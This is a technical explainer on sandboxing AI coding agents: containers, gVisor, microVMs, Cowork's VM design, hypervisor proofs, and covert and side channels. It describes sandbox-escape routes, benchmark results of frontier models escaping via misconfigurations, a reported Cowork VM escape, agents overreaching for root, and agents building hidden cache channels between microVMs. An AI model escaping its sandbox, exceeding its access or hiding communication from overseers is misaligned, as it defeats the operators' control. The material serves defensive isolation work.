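A single kernel enforces all of these mechanisms and keeps the records of every container's namespaces, memory limit, capabilities and filter in its own memory. If a flaw lets a workload run its own code in kernel mode, the workload can edit any of these records and read the host's files and the memory of other containers. One such flaw is therefore enough to break the isolation between all the containers that share the kernel.

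gVisor's *Security Model* describes one such flaw, known as Dirty Cow. A race condition in the kernel's handling of memory could give an ordinary program control of a page of memory that belonged to the system. The attack went through particular kernel features, so a container that withheld all of them would probably have been safe.

gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a workload under such restrictions as "only one system call away from host compromise". This is structurally accurate, but it makes escape sound easier than it is, because the attacker still needs an unpatched flaw that the filter doesn't block. An operator who runs only their own agent on a machine with nothing else of value may reasonably accept that risk. The risk is greater for a company that runs strangers' agents side by side, because any of its customers could be the attacker.

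### Settings that remove the boundary

A workload can also escape a container without a kernel flaw if the operator has misconfigured the container. Three settings are well-known causes.

Privileged mode is a Docker option for programs that need direct access to hardware or need to manage containers. It gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, and it turns off the default system-call filter. The container keeps its namespaces, but a workload that can use the host's disk directly can read files that have no path inside the container.

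A writable host folder is a risk when the host relies on its contents. A container's mount namespace includes any folders the operator attaches, and coding agents normally get a writable project folder. If a writable folder holds the host's startup scripts or login keys, the workload can change what the host runs or who can log in. Even a project folder carries some of this risk, because the developer may later run the agent's build script outside the container. Making the folder read-only prevents changes, but the workload can still read and disclose its contents, and Anthropic warns that code folders often contain passwords and access keys.

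Docker's commands travel through a management socket, a connection point that looks like a file, to a service that usually runs on the host with administrator rights. A workload that can reach this socket can have the service do things on the host that the workload could not do itself. The risk of exposing a socket depends on how much the service at the other end can do. Anthropic's hardened example also attaches a socket, but it connects to a proxy that can limit requests to approved destinations.

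In the previous section's formula, these settings enlarge *A*(*p*), what the policy allows, whereas a kernel flaw belongs to *U*(*m*), what the mechanism can't prevent. They need different remedies, because a kernel update that repairs a flaw doesn't change a dangerous setting, and a settings check that finds the exposed socket can't find an unknown kernel flaw. Such checks don't slow anything down once the container is running. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends the "restricted" security standard in Kubernetes, under which the cluster refuses to start containers that are privileged, attach host folders or use the host's namespaces.

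*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, introduced SandboxEscapeBench for the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2026, frontier models tested on the benchmark escaped through known misconfigurations but did not solve the kernel-level scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. Stronger models have appeared since. AISI expected the capability to improve and extend to harder cases, and its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The kernel-level failures are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

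### Process sandboxes in coding agents

A developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop usually wants it to use the tools and files already there, which a container image makes harder. Claude Code's sandbox therefore restricts individual commands in place. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces, so the result resembles a container without an image. macOS has no equivalent of Linux namespaces, so the sandbox there uses Seatbelt, which makes the kernel check a process's operations against a profile of rules. On both systems, network traffic must go through a proxy that allows only listed domains.

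By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets a command read files but write only inside the workspace, and it blocks network connections. It restricts reading less than a typical container, which leaves out the owner's home folder unless someone attaches it. A sandboxed command can read the owner's keys unless someone excludes them, and the network block then stops it from sending them elsewhere.

Anthropic's guide rates the isolation of its process sandbox as "good (secure defaults)" and that of Docker containers as "setup dependent". On Linux, the same kernel enforces both with much the same features, so the ratings mostly reflect configuration. An operator can make a Docker container stricter than the process sandbox, or looser, for example by attaching Docker's management socket.

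Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts with this sandbox, which measures convenience rather than how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Convenience still matters for security, because many developers use no sandbox at all, and they are more likely to keep one switched on if it interrupts them less. But the process sandbox shares the host's kernel, as a container does, and Anthropic suggests gVisor or a separate virtual machine for anyone who needs kernel-level isolation.

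### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor's substitute kernel is a user-mode program called the Sentry. Its developers reimplemented the system-call interface, memory management, file systems and network software from scratch. They used Go, a programming language that rules out most of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

Some requests never reach the host. When a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table that it keeps for the sandbox and returns the answer. The host's list of processes doesn't include the sandbox's programs at all. Reading the project's README takes more steps, because the file is on the host:

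1. `cat` makes a system call to open the file. The host's kernel does not carry it out, and control passes to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry asks the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more rights, for the file. The Gofer opens it and passes back a file descriptor, which is a handle to that one open file.
3. `cat` makes a second call, to read the file. The Sentry makes a read call of its own on the descriptor and gives `cat` the contents.

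The Sentry never forwards the workload's own system calls, so the workload can cause the host to read a file that the operator has made available, but it can't pass arguments it has crafted to the host's kernel.

Systrap, gVisor's default interception method, uses seccomp differently. Its filter makes the kernel stop each system call and send the process a signal, and gVisor then handles the call. An alternative method uses the processor's virtualization features. With either method, a user can check which kernel is handling calls by reading the kernel log. Under gVisor, the log consists of made-up startup messages such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

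The Sentry itself runs under tight restrictions. In the strictest configuration it can't open files, create network sockets or start other programs, and gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) notes that these restrictions still apply if an attacker takes over the Sentry. Seccomp is much more effective here than around a coding agent because the Sentry is a single program, and its developers know exactly which system calls it makes.

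gVisor concludes that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. For most attacks through system calls this seems right, and it is a large improvement on needing one flaw. It isn't a guarantee. The workload still reaches the host's kernel indirectly, as the README example shows, and interception itself depends on that kernel. A flaw in one of those paths might not require a compromised Sentry.

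gVisor also leaves several problems where they were:

- The workload can still use everything the operator gave it, including a badly chosen host folder.
- An attacker who compromises the software that starts containers could have it start one without gVisor.
- Two customers' workloads in the same sandbox have no protection from each other, so each customer needs a separate one.
- Limits on memory and processor time still come from the host's control groups.
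- Leaks through the processor's shared hardware remain possible. Sandboxes can also share host memory when they use the same file, as gVisor's *Resource Model* explains.

Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service, and gives each session a new file system. This isolation is appropriate because the code runs on Anthropic's own servers, where the company has to protect its infrastructure and keep its customers isolated from one another.

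### What the second kernel costs

gVisor adds almost no overhead to computation, because the processor runs the workload's instructions directly, but it makes system calls slower. gVisor (2021) reports that in production use at the Chinese financial company Ant, intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. This overhead is fixed, so the relative slowdown is much smaller for the many calls that already take several microseconds. These figures predate Systrap.

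Anthropic's guide puts the overhead at roughly zero for computation and a factor of two for simple system calls. For programs that constantly open and close files, it gives a slowdown of up to 10 to 200 times. It does not say how anyone measured this. The effect on a whole task depends on the mix. If a task spends a fraction *f* of its normal running time on each kind of work, and gVisor slows that kind by a factor *s*, the total slowdown is

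$$S = \sum_i f_i s_i$$

A hypothetical task spends 90% of its time computing, 8% on simple system calls and 2% on opening and closing files. If the simple system calls take twice as long and opening and closing files takes 10 times as long, the whole task takes 0.90 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 1.26 times as long. If opening and closing files instead takes 200 times as long, the task takes about five times as long, and nearly all of the increase comes from those file operations.

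*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports much lower overhead for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Sequential file reads were about 20 to 40% slower under gVisor, and opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the network delay added at most 1% to that time. Maiti considers the file overhead acceptable because the agents did not have to wait for files before calling the model.

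These figures are consistent with Anthropic's. A sequential read incurs the overhead of opening a file only once. A coding agent that installs packages or searches a large project opens thousands of small files, so its performance could be far closer to the bad end of Anthropic's range. Maiti's result is good evidence for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model, but not for agents that compile software.

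Broader measurements of gVisor cover older versions. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) analysed network throughput, file opening through the Gofer, startup, memory use and system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* covers a similar range and separates overhead that follows from the design from overhead that better code could reduce. It attributes the overhead of interception to the design and most of the network overhead to the implementation. Most of its tests use ptrace, an older interception method with by far the highest structural overhead, so they make gVisor look slower than it now is for most users.

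File performance results also depend heavily on the test. In the mailing-list thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a user reports that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container on a disk benchmark. An extra layer of software can't speed up a disk, so the two set-ups probably differed in something like caching. An operator can best measure the slowdown by timing the agent's actual tasks.

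gVisor can also cause compatibility problems. A program can use a Linux feature only if gVisor's developers have reimplemented it, and a reimplementation may differ from the original in small ways. When people train or test agents on software-engineering tasks, a task can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. A gVisor post about checking tens of thousands of such cases describes first running a failing task in an ordinary container to see whether it fails there too. If it fails only under gVisor, the cause may be missing system information, a difference in how files behave, or a timing bug in the task exposed by slower system calls.

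## What does a virtual machine boundary add?

A virtual machine gives each workload its own kernel. gVisor also puts a second kernel under the workload, but its developers had to write that kernel from scratch. A virtual machine runs an ordinary Linux kernel as the guest, and the processor and hypervisor isolate it from the host. A flaw in the guest kernel therefore exposes only that guest. The workload can reach the host only through a small set of emulated devices and the hypervisor itself, instead of through a few hundred system calls.

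The blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* explains that containers share the kernel's network software, file caches and memory allocators, while each virtual machine has its own. The host receives mostly simple requests from a virtual machine, such as to read a particular block of a disk.

### How the processor confines a guest

Popek and Goldberg's monitor ran the guest's kernel in user mode and relied on every sensitive instruction to trap. Older Intel processors did not meet that condition. For example, kernels use `POPF`, among other instructions, to switch interrupts on and off. In user mode, `POPF` left the interrupt setting unchanged and did not trap, so the monitor could not intervene. Intel and AMD fixed this in the mid-2000s by adding a guest mode with its own user and kernel modes. An unmodified kernel can run there with what looks like full privilege.

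On Linux the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. A guest runs as follows:

1. KVM prepares a record for each of the guest's processors. It holds the guest's registers, the host's registers and a list of operations that must stop the guest.
2. KVM switches the processor into guest mode, and the guest's code runs directly on the hardware.
3. When the agent's `cat` makes a system call, the processor switches from the guest's user mode to the guest's kernel mode. The host takes no part in this.
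4. The guest kernel needs a disk block, so it writes to the control address of its imitated disk. The processor stops the guest, saves its registers and returns control to KVM with a code for the reason. This is a VM exit.
5. KVM handles some exits itself. For this one it passes control to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host, which reads the data through a normal system call and copies it into the guest's memory. KVM then resumes the guest.

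Memory needs separate treatment, because the guest kernel expects to manage it. Any kernel keeps page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. In a guest, the result of that translation is only a guest-physical address. The processor translates it again, using a second set of tables that the hypervisor keeps out of the guest's reach. If *g* is the guest's own translation and *h* is the hypervisor's, a program that uses address *v* reaches real memory at

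$$h(g(v))$$

A workload with administrator rights in the guest can change *g* however it likes. It cannot change *h*, so every access either lands in memory that the hypervisor assigned to this guest or causes an exit. Apart from pages that the host shares on purpose, guests *A* and *B* have separate memory if

$$\operatorname{range}(h_A) \cap \operatorname{range}(h_B) = \varnothing$$

and the host's memory is safe from both if neither range includes any of it. (A physical device that the host hands to a guest, such as a graphics card, can also write to memory. The host needs another hardware unit, the IOMMU, to confine that.)

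The second translation slows memory access. With four levels of tables, an ordinary lookup takes up to four memory reads. In a guest, the processor must first translate the address used in each of those reads, which takes up to four reads of the hypervisor's tables. That makes 20 reads, and translating the final address takes four more, so the worst case is 24. Processors cache the results, so most programs rarely need all 24 reads.

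### What the guest can still reach

The guest can still cause exits, and software on the host must handle each one. KVM is the most sensitive part of that software because it runs with the full privilege of the host's kernel. A serious flaw in KVM can give an attacker control of the host in one step.

The monitor has less privilege but usually more code. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes QEMU, a widely used monitor, as having more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices, and needing up to 270 different system calls. KVM added another 120,000 lines. Each emulated device has to interpret requests from the guest kernel, and a hostile guest can deliberately send malformed ones. An attacker who takes over the monitor this way gets the rights of one host process and has to attack the rest of the host from there.

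In *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, Huici puts the trusted computing base of a virtual machine at about 250,000 lines, all of it hypervisor, and that of a container at about 40 million, nearly all of it the Linux kernel. Huici runs Unikraft, which sells virtual machine technology, and he calls the numbers rough. They also measure different things. The 40 million lines are the whole kernel source, most of which a given machine never loads, while the 250,000 leave out the monitor and the host kernel that KVM is part of. Agache and colleagues say that Firecracker inherits a larger trusted computing base because it leaves scheduling, memory management and disk access to Linux.

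The better argument for virtual machines is that they limit how much of the host kernel's code a workload can reach. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that running a program in a virtual machine makes the host call fewer of its kernel functions than running it directly. They also cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, which in Amazon's experience is the code a virtual machine monitor mostly uses. A virtual machine still depends on a very large host kernel, but it mostly runs a small part of it that contains few of the bugs.

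The guest can also use anything the operator shares with it. For example, Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, shares the current project folder by default, so the agent edits the developer's own files. Docker warns that some of these files run automatically during normal work, including Git hooks, which `git diff` doesn't show. An optional mode gives the agent a private copy and makes the original read-only.

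### What a microVM leaves out

Amazon's Lambda service runs short pieces of code, called functions, for hundreds of thousands of customers. It originally gave each customer a virtual machine and kept that customer's functions apart with containers. But a strict system-call filter broke some customers' programs, and fixed-size virtual machines were hard to fill efficiently. Giving every function its own virtual machine would have solved both problems, but ordinary virtual machines used too much memory and typically took seconds to start.

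Firecracker keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with its own minimal monitor. It gives a guest only a network card, a disk, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller. It has no BIOS, USB, video, sound or PCI bus, and it can't boot Windows or move a running guest to another server. The monitor is about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and about 1,400 of those lines implement the disk.

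Firecracker leaves out folder sharing purely for security and instead gives the guest a disk made of numbered blocks. To share a folder, the host has to interpret file names, permissions and links for the guest, which exposes much more host code. Agents on a laptop often need a shared folder, so their sandboxes tend to give up this protection.

A program called the jailer starts each Firecracker process under restrictions much like those of a container, with namespaces, few privileges and a filter that permits 24 system calls. The filter works well because, as with gVisor's Sentry, the developers know which calls their own program makes. An attacker who takes over the monitor is still confined by these restrictions, which act as a second barrier.

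Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. They measured the virtual machine monitor's memory overhead at about 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU. Lambda's smallest functions used 128 MB, so a server with 1 TB of memory could hold about 8,000 of them. The monitors for those functions would take about 24 GB with Firecracker and roughly another terabyte with QEMU.

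The start-up figures depend less on the monitor. All the monitors in the test booted the same stripped-down Linux kernel, and a preconfigured Firecracker process took about half as long as QEMU. A standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds in the same set-up, so someone who boots an ordinary distribution under Firecracker will lose most of the speed. According to Huici, "micro" describes the monitor, so a 10 GB Ubuntu image that runs on Firecracker still counts as a microVM. It also has the same hardware boundary as any other KVM guest.

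Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda when a customer's request was waiting, so each server keeps a few guests already running. The average number it needs is

$$L = \lambda W$$

where λ is the rate at which new guests are needed and *W* is the time to create one. At 40 new guests a second, the server needs 40 × 0.125 = 5 spares. If each took two seconds to start, it would need 80, all of them occupying memory.

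Firecracker's weak point was input and output. The test server's disks could do over 340,000 small reads a second, but a Firecracker guest managed only about 13,000 because Firecracker handled them one at a time. Network throughput was about 15 gigabits a second, against 44 on the host. Firecracker's developers expected to improve both, so the 2020 numbers may well be out of date. They probably also matter less for a coding agent than they seem to, because the guest's kernel keeps recently used files in its own memory. A program can reopen the same thousand small files without involving the host, whereas under gVisor, opening files is among the slowest operations.

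### A virtual machine under each container

Firecracker runs virtual machines, but most operators package their software as containers. Kata Containers runs those containers inside virtual machines. For each new group of containers in Kubernetes, Kata starts a small virtual machine with a minimal Linux kernel. A helper program inside the virtual machine then creates the containers, with the usual namespaces and control groups. Kata originally used QEMU as its virtual machine monitor, but it can also use lighter ones.

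A workload that escapes from such a container is still inside the guest and would have to cross the virtual machine boundary to reach the host. Containers in the same group share the guest's kernel, so Kata protects them from each other no better than Docker would. An operator has to put two agents in different groups to keep them apart.

| Boundary | Kernel shared with the host? | Interface exposed to the workload | Cost | What must fail before the workload reaches the host |
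|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Yes | Every host system call that the filter allows | Almost none | The host's kernel, or the software that sets up the container |
| gVisor | Indirectly, through the Sentry | The Sentry's version of Linux, and the host code behind it | Slower system calls, and much slower opening of files | Usually the Sentry and then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | No | KVM and a handful of imitated devices | Under 5 MB and 125 milliseconds in Amazon's tests, plus the guest kernel's own memory | KVM alone, or the monitor and then the restrictions around it |
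| Full virtual machine | No | KVM and, with QEMU, up to 40 or more devices | About 131 MB with QEMU, and typically seconds to start | KVM alone, or the monitor and then any restrictions around it |

The last column covers software flaws only. In every row, a badly chosen shared folder can make all of them unnecessary.

That column omits the guest's own kernel because many products give the agent administrator rights inside the guest, so that it can install whatever it needs. Docker Sandboxes does this, and Docker states that it relies on the hypervisor boundary for isolation, not on separation of rights inside the virtual machine.

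### OpenAI's case for microVMs

At the AI Engineer World's Fair on July 1, 2026, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj explained how the company isolates code that its agents write, according to The Stack. He objected to containers because they share the host's kernel, and to gVisor because an attacker could compromise it and then attack the host from there. OpenAI therefore chose microVMs, where even an agent that controls the guest kernel has only the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor and the emulated devices left to attack. Bhardwaj said this made escape substantially harder, but did not claim it was impossible.

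He was also thinking of agents with no hostile purpose. A capable model might go too far in pursuing its task and try to gain administrator privileges.

The case for microVMs over containers is strong. The case for them over gVisor is less clear-cut, because an attacker who takes over either a microVM's monitor or gVisor's Sentry still needs a second step to escape. A single flaw in KVM can also be enough to escape a microVM, while gVisor doesn't use KVM by default. However, the microVM exposes a smaller interface to a hostile program, since Firecracker has to imitate only four simple devices and the Sentry has to imitate most of Linux. The microVM is also more compatible, because the agent gets a real Linux kernel and can even run Docker inside it.

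MicroVMs can be hard for smaller operators to run because they need the processor's virtualization features. These may be slow or unavailable on a rented cloud server, which is often a virtual machine itself. Lambda avoids this problem by running Firecracker on whole physical servers. Operators without physical servers can use gVisor, which runs almost anywhere.

### Where Cowork runs the agent

Anthropic built Cowork for people who may not read shell commands, so it did not want the agent's safety to depend on users approving them. The first version ran the entire agent, including the loop that calls the model, in a virtual machine on the user's computer, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. Passwords stayed in the host's keychain. Anthropic points out that nothing outside this virtual machine could let a command run outside it, an advantage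 over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox can decide to run a command unsandboxed.

Anthropic moved the agent loop from the guest to the host to make Cowork more reliable, and kept code execution in the guest. Before the move, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the file and web tools now keep working when the virtual machine fails, and shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the guest, they broke when it was updated, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host.

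Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent executes. This is true of shell commands but less so of the agent's other tools. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which describes the version for US government agencies, lists the built-in file tools, web fetching and the connector client among the components that run outside the virtual machine. Approval prompts, administrators' rules and a list of allowed hosts govern them. A mistake in the application's check on file paths can now expose files on the host, where previously the virtual machine would have contained it. But code in the guest can no longer rewrite the agent loop.

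Developers face the same choice with Claude Code. Its built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so the file tools and tool servers run directly on the host. Anthropic also documents setups that put the whole process in a container or virtual machine, which restricts those tools too.

Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms still work when a workload has administrator access in the guest, because they operate outside the guest kernel. They are probably the hypervisor boundary and the vsock channel, a direct connection between guest and host that bypasses the ordinary network, since Anthropic names these two as the protections for the user's workspace in a comparison of its products. The other four depend on the guest and presumably include the system-call restrictions and the separate user account for each session, which a workload that controls the guest kernel can switch off.

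In a July 2026 finding reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at the company Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to become administrator in the guest, then reached files across the whole Mac through a writable shared mount. They didn't need a flaw in the hypervisor. The guest's kernel seems to have enforced the limit to the user's chosen folders, so compromising the kernel removed that limit. The version released afterwards runs in the cloud by default, 9to5Mac reports, but people who run Cowork locally have to tighten the settings themselves.

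A virtual machine also hides the agent from the owner's security software. Companies often run endpoint detection tools, which monitor the processes on each employee's computer, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to these tools as a single process whose contents they can't inspect. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

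### A microVM on a developer's Mac

SideKernel brings the same kind of boundary to coding agents on a Mac. Prasakis wrote its monitor on top of Apple's framework and used a ready-made guest kernel from Kata Containers. One command starts a new microVM with the current folder attached. A small proxy on the host adds the agent's credentials to its requests to the model, so the credentials stay out of the guest after the first login.

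Prasakis deliberately weakened the boundary to make SideKernel more convenient. The agent can change or destroy anything in the attached folder. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the host, and Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service there. He accepts these risks because his survey suggested that inconvenience keeps people from using sandboxes at all.

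Of the survey's 68 respondents, 26 ran a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Among those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Making sandboxes easier to use may therefore help keep current users more than it attracts new ones. A sandbox that the agent turns on by default would probably reach more people who have never used one.

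The true share of sandbox users could be higher or lower than the survey's 38%. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis thinks the general figure is lower. But 7 respondents who said they had "never" used a sandbox also said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all 7 had it switched on, the share in the sample would be 33 out of 68, or 49%.

In 23 tests of whether a sandbox offered a particular convenience, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three competitors passed 12. Prasakis designed the tests and ran them on his own product. None of the tests measured resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Its claim to security depends on the general argument for microVMs and on Apple's framework.

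### Two flaws in a row

It is tempting to multiply the layers. Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 0.2 chance of finding a usable flaw in the guest's kernel (*G*) and a 0.05 chance of finding one in the monitor (*M*). These are made-up numbers. If an escape needs both, and the two are independent, then

$$P(G \cap M) = 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

Without independence, the correct formula is

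$$P(G \cap M) = P(G)\,P(M \mid G)$$

and the two original numbers only tell us that the answer lies between 0 and 0.05. At the top of that range, everyone who can break the monitor can also break the guest kernel, and the guest kernel adds no protection.

One reason to expect a result above 0.01 is that attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in five is highly capable and finds the kernel flaw with probability 0.8 and the monitor flaw with probability 0.25. The others find the kernel flaw with probability 0.05 and never find the monitor flaw. The overall chances are still 0.2 and 0.05, but the chance of finding both is now 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, four times what multiplying the overall chances would give. An AI agent that is good at finding flaws in one large C program is presumably good at finding them in another.

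The guest and the host often both run Linux, so the same bug can exist in both kernels. An operator who is slow to update one may also be slow to update the other. A processor defect can undermine both layers at once.

Sometimes the multiplication doesn't apply. If the product gives the agent administrator rights in the guest, as Docker Sandboxes does, the first factor is 1 and the result is 0.05. In the Cowork finding, the shared mount made the second factor unnecessary, so with this example's numbers the chance of reaching the host's files would have been 0.2. Most of that risk came from the shared mount, which the calculation doesn't include.

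### What a proof about a hypervisor covers

Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough for people to analyse completely, and some researchers have tried to build one. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), which is itself about proving memory isolation, cites a 2009 project to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V. The best-known result for KVM is SeKVM, which a group at Columbia University published in 2021.

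KVM is far too large and too closely tied to Linux for a complete proof, so the Columbia group split it. A core of a few thousand lines runs at a higher privilege level on Arm processors and controls the second layer of address translation, the *h* above. The rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel run at a lower privilege level and cannot access the guests' private memory. The proof covers the core and treats everything else on the host as potentially hostile.

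What they proved is that private data does not influence what others can observe. Let *p* be another guest, or the unverified part of the host. Write σ₁ ~ₚ σ₂ if two states of the machine look the same to *p*, and σ′ for the state after the next step. The property is roughly

$$\sigma_1 \sim_p \sigma_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_1' \sim_p \sigma_2'$$

If two machines differ only in one guest's secrets, observer *p* cannot tell them apart, however long they run. This guarantee does not cover data that a guest deliberately releases. A proof-checking program verified the argument.

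The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled, that the machine starts with the right core, and that guests encrypt what they send to disks and networks. It doesn't cover physical attacks or leaks through timing, and it doesn't guarantee that the host will keep running a guest.

The proof also doesn't cover the files on the host, which matter to an owner worried about an agent. The monitor and the host's Linux kernel are both unverified, and if an agent takes over both, the proof still guarantees only the privacy of other guests' memory, not the safety of those files. This guarantee is very useful to a cloud company with thousands of customers but of little use to a developer running one agent on one laptop.

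Later in 2021, a follow-up removed the original model's unrealistic assumption that all processors see changes to memory in the same order. Real Arm processors often reorder them. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) instead covers the AMD hardware that encrypts a guest's memory and protects its registers even from a compromised hypervisor. That hardware protects a guest from its host, the opposite of what the developer with the laptop needs.

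## What do separate virtual machines still share in the hardware?

Separate virtual machines on one host share whatever the hypervisor does not divide between them, including processor caches, branch predictors, memory chips, disks, processor time, firmware and sometimes a graphics card. A guest can't read another guest's memory, but it may detect that its own memory is slower when the other guest is busy.

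The hypervisor separates the guests' architectural state, meaning the memory and registers that instructions can read and change. To run faster, a processor also keeps microarchitectural state, such as copies of recently used data and records of which way recent branches went. Instructions can't read this state directly, but it affects how long they take.

| Shared part | What guests have in common | Main property at risk |
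|---|---|---|
| Processor caches | Space for fast copies of recently used memory | Confidentiality |
| Branch predictors | Records that the processor uses to guess what a program will do next | Confidentiality |
| Memory cells | Neighbouring rows on one chip | Integrity |
| Storage and processor time | Queues, in which one guest's work delays another's | Unauthorised signalling |
| Accelerators, such as graphics cards | The card's memory, caches and firmware | Confidentiality and integrity |
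| Devices with direct memory access | A path to the host's memory that avoids the processor | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Firmware | Code beneath every guest, which outlives each of them | All of the above |

### Covert channels and side channels

Covert channels and side channels can use the same physical effect, but only a covert channel requires the sender to cooperate. Suppose two guests share a cache. When one uses a lot of memory, it pushes the other's data out of the cache, and the other's next reads take longer. If the first guest does this on purpose, in a pattern known to both, they have a covert channel. If it is only encrypting a file, and the delays happen to depend on its key, the other guest has a side channel.

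Side channels and covert channels need different defences. A program can protect itself from many side channels with constant-time code, whose instruction order and memory addresses don't depend on a secret. This does nothing against a covert channel, because the sender is leaking information on purpose. Only someone outside both guests, usually the operator, can close a covert channel, which makes this a hardware version of Lampson's confinement problem.

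A covert channel matters most when an agent without a network connection holds a secret and an accomplice on the same machine has a connection. Network monitoring doesn't detect the secret leaving the first sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October 2026 that, in tests, agents in separate microVMs on one host could exchange synthetic secrets through shared resources when asked to. OpenAI had usually pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, and most of the channels were slow.

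People have built such channels for years. Tom's Hardware cites a 2017 paper that demonstrated one between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, fast enough to carry a remote login session.

The two parties also have to be on the same machine. Suppose an operator places guests at random on 1,000 hosts, and one sender has 100 possible receivers. The chance that at least one receiver shares the sender's host is

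$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

With ten senders on different hosts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator who runs many copies of one agent shouldn't rely on luck to keep them apart.

### What a slow channel can carry

A simple model of a covert channel has the sender transmit one of two symbols at a time, while the receiver misreads each with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each symbol can carry at most

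$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Take 1,000 symbols a second and 5% errors as illustrative inputs. *H*(0.05) is about 0.286, so the channel carries about 0.714 bits per symbol, or 714 bits a second.

Sending a 256-bit encryption key through the channel would take about 0.36 seconds. Sending a terabyte, the size of a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take about 355 years. These times assume the channel runs at full capacity, and a real pair of agents would need extra time to synchronise and correct errors.

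Noise alone protects a key poorly. At 1,000 symbols a second with an error rate of 45%, which is barely better than guessing, the channel's capacity is still about 7 bits a second, enough to leak the key in about 35 seconds. To make the leak take a day, an operator would have to reduce the capacity to about one bit every five or six minutes.

A slow channel is therefore a small threat to model weights and a serious one to passwords. An operator can better protect passwords by keeping them out of the sandbox, as Anthropic's credential proxy does, or by making them expire quickly.

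### Leaks through the branch predictor

Researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws, in January 2018. Processors avoid waiting by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. The branch predictor makes these guesses from past behaviour. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data those instructions loaded can stay in the cache, and an attacker may be able to infer it by timing memory accesses. A program that shares the predictor with another program can sometimes influence the guesses made for that program.

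Spectre showed that memory protection controls the results of instructions but not necessarily the traces they leave in the processor. An isolation boundary has to handle those traces separately. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found that the boundary between a guest virtual machine and its monitor did not fully isolate them.

The VMScape attack lets a malicious guest on KVM read secrets from QEMU, the virtual machine monitor. Solar Designer (2025), in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, quotes the researchers' finding that the branch predictor on every AMD Zen processor, up to Zen 5, can't distinguish host from guest execution. Recent Intel processors isolate the two better, though with gaps. The attack reads 32 bytes a second on a Zen 4 host, according to the paper's abstract, which Semiconductor Engineering reproduces. At that rate, reading a 256-bit disk encryption key takes one second once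 the attacker has located it, while reading a gigabyte takes about a year.

Linux already protected programs from one another when it switched between them, but the monitor can run after a VM exit without such a switch. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel now records when a processor has run a potentially malicious guest and clears the predictor before control first returns to a user-mode program such as QEMU. The kernel skips the clearing if KVM handles the exit itself and resumes the guest.

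Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that the slowdown is greatest for workloads that often switch between the hypervisor and user mode. The ETH Zurich researchers found little slowdown in common scenarios. An agent that installs packages all day probably slows down more than one that mostly computes, because its disk and network requests go through the monitor.

The leak also depended on how the software used the processor. Solar Designer reports that the Xen hypervisor wasn't affected, and quotes an explanation from Olivier Lambert, whose company sells Xen-based software. Lambert says Xen guests pass device requests through queues that another processor core usually handles, whereas a KVM guest often triggers QEMU directly on its own core.

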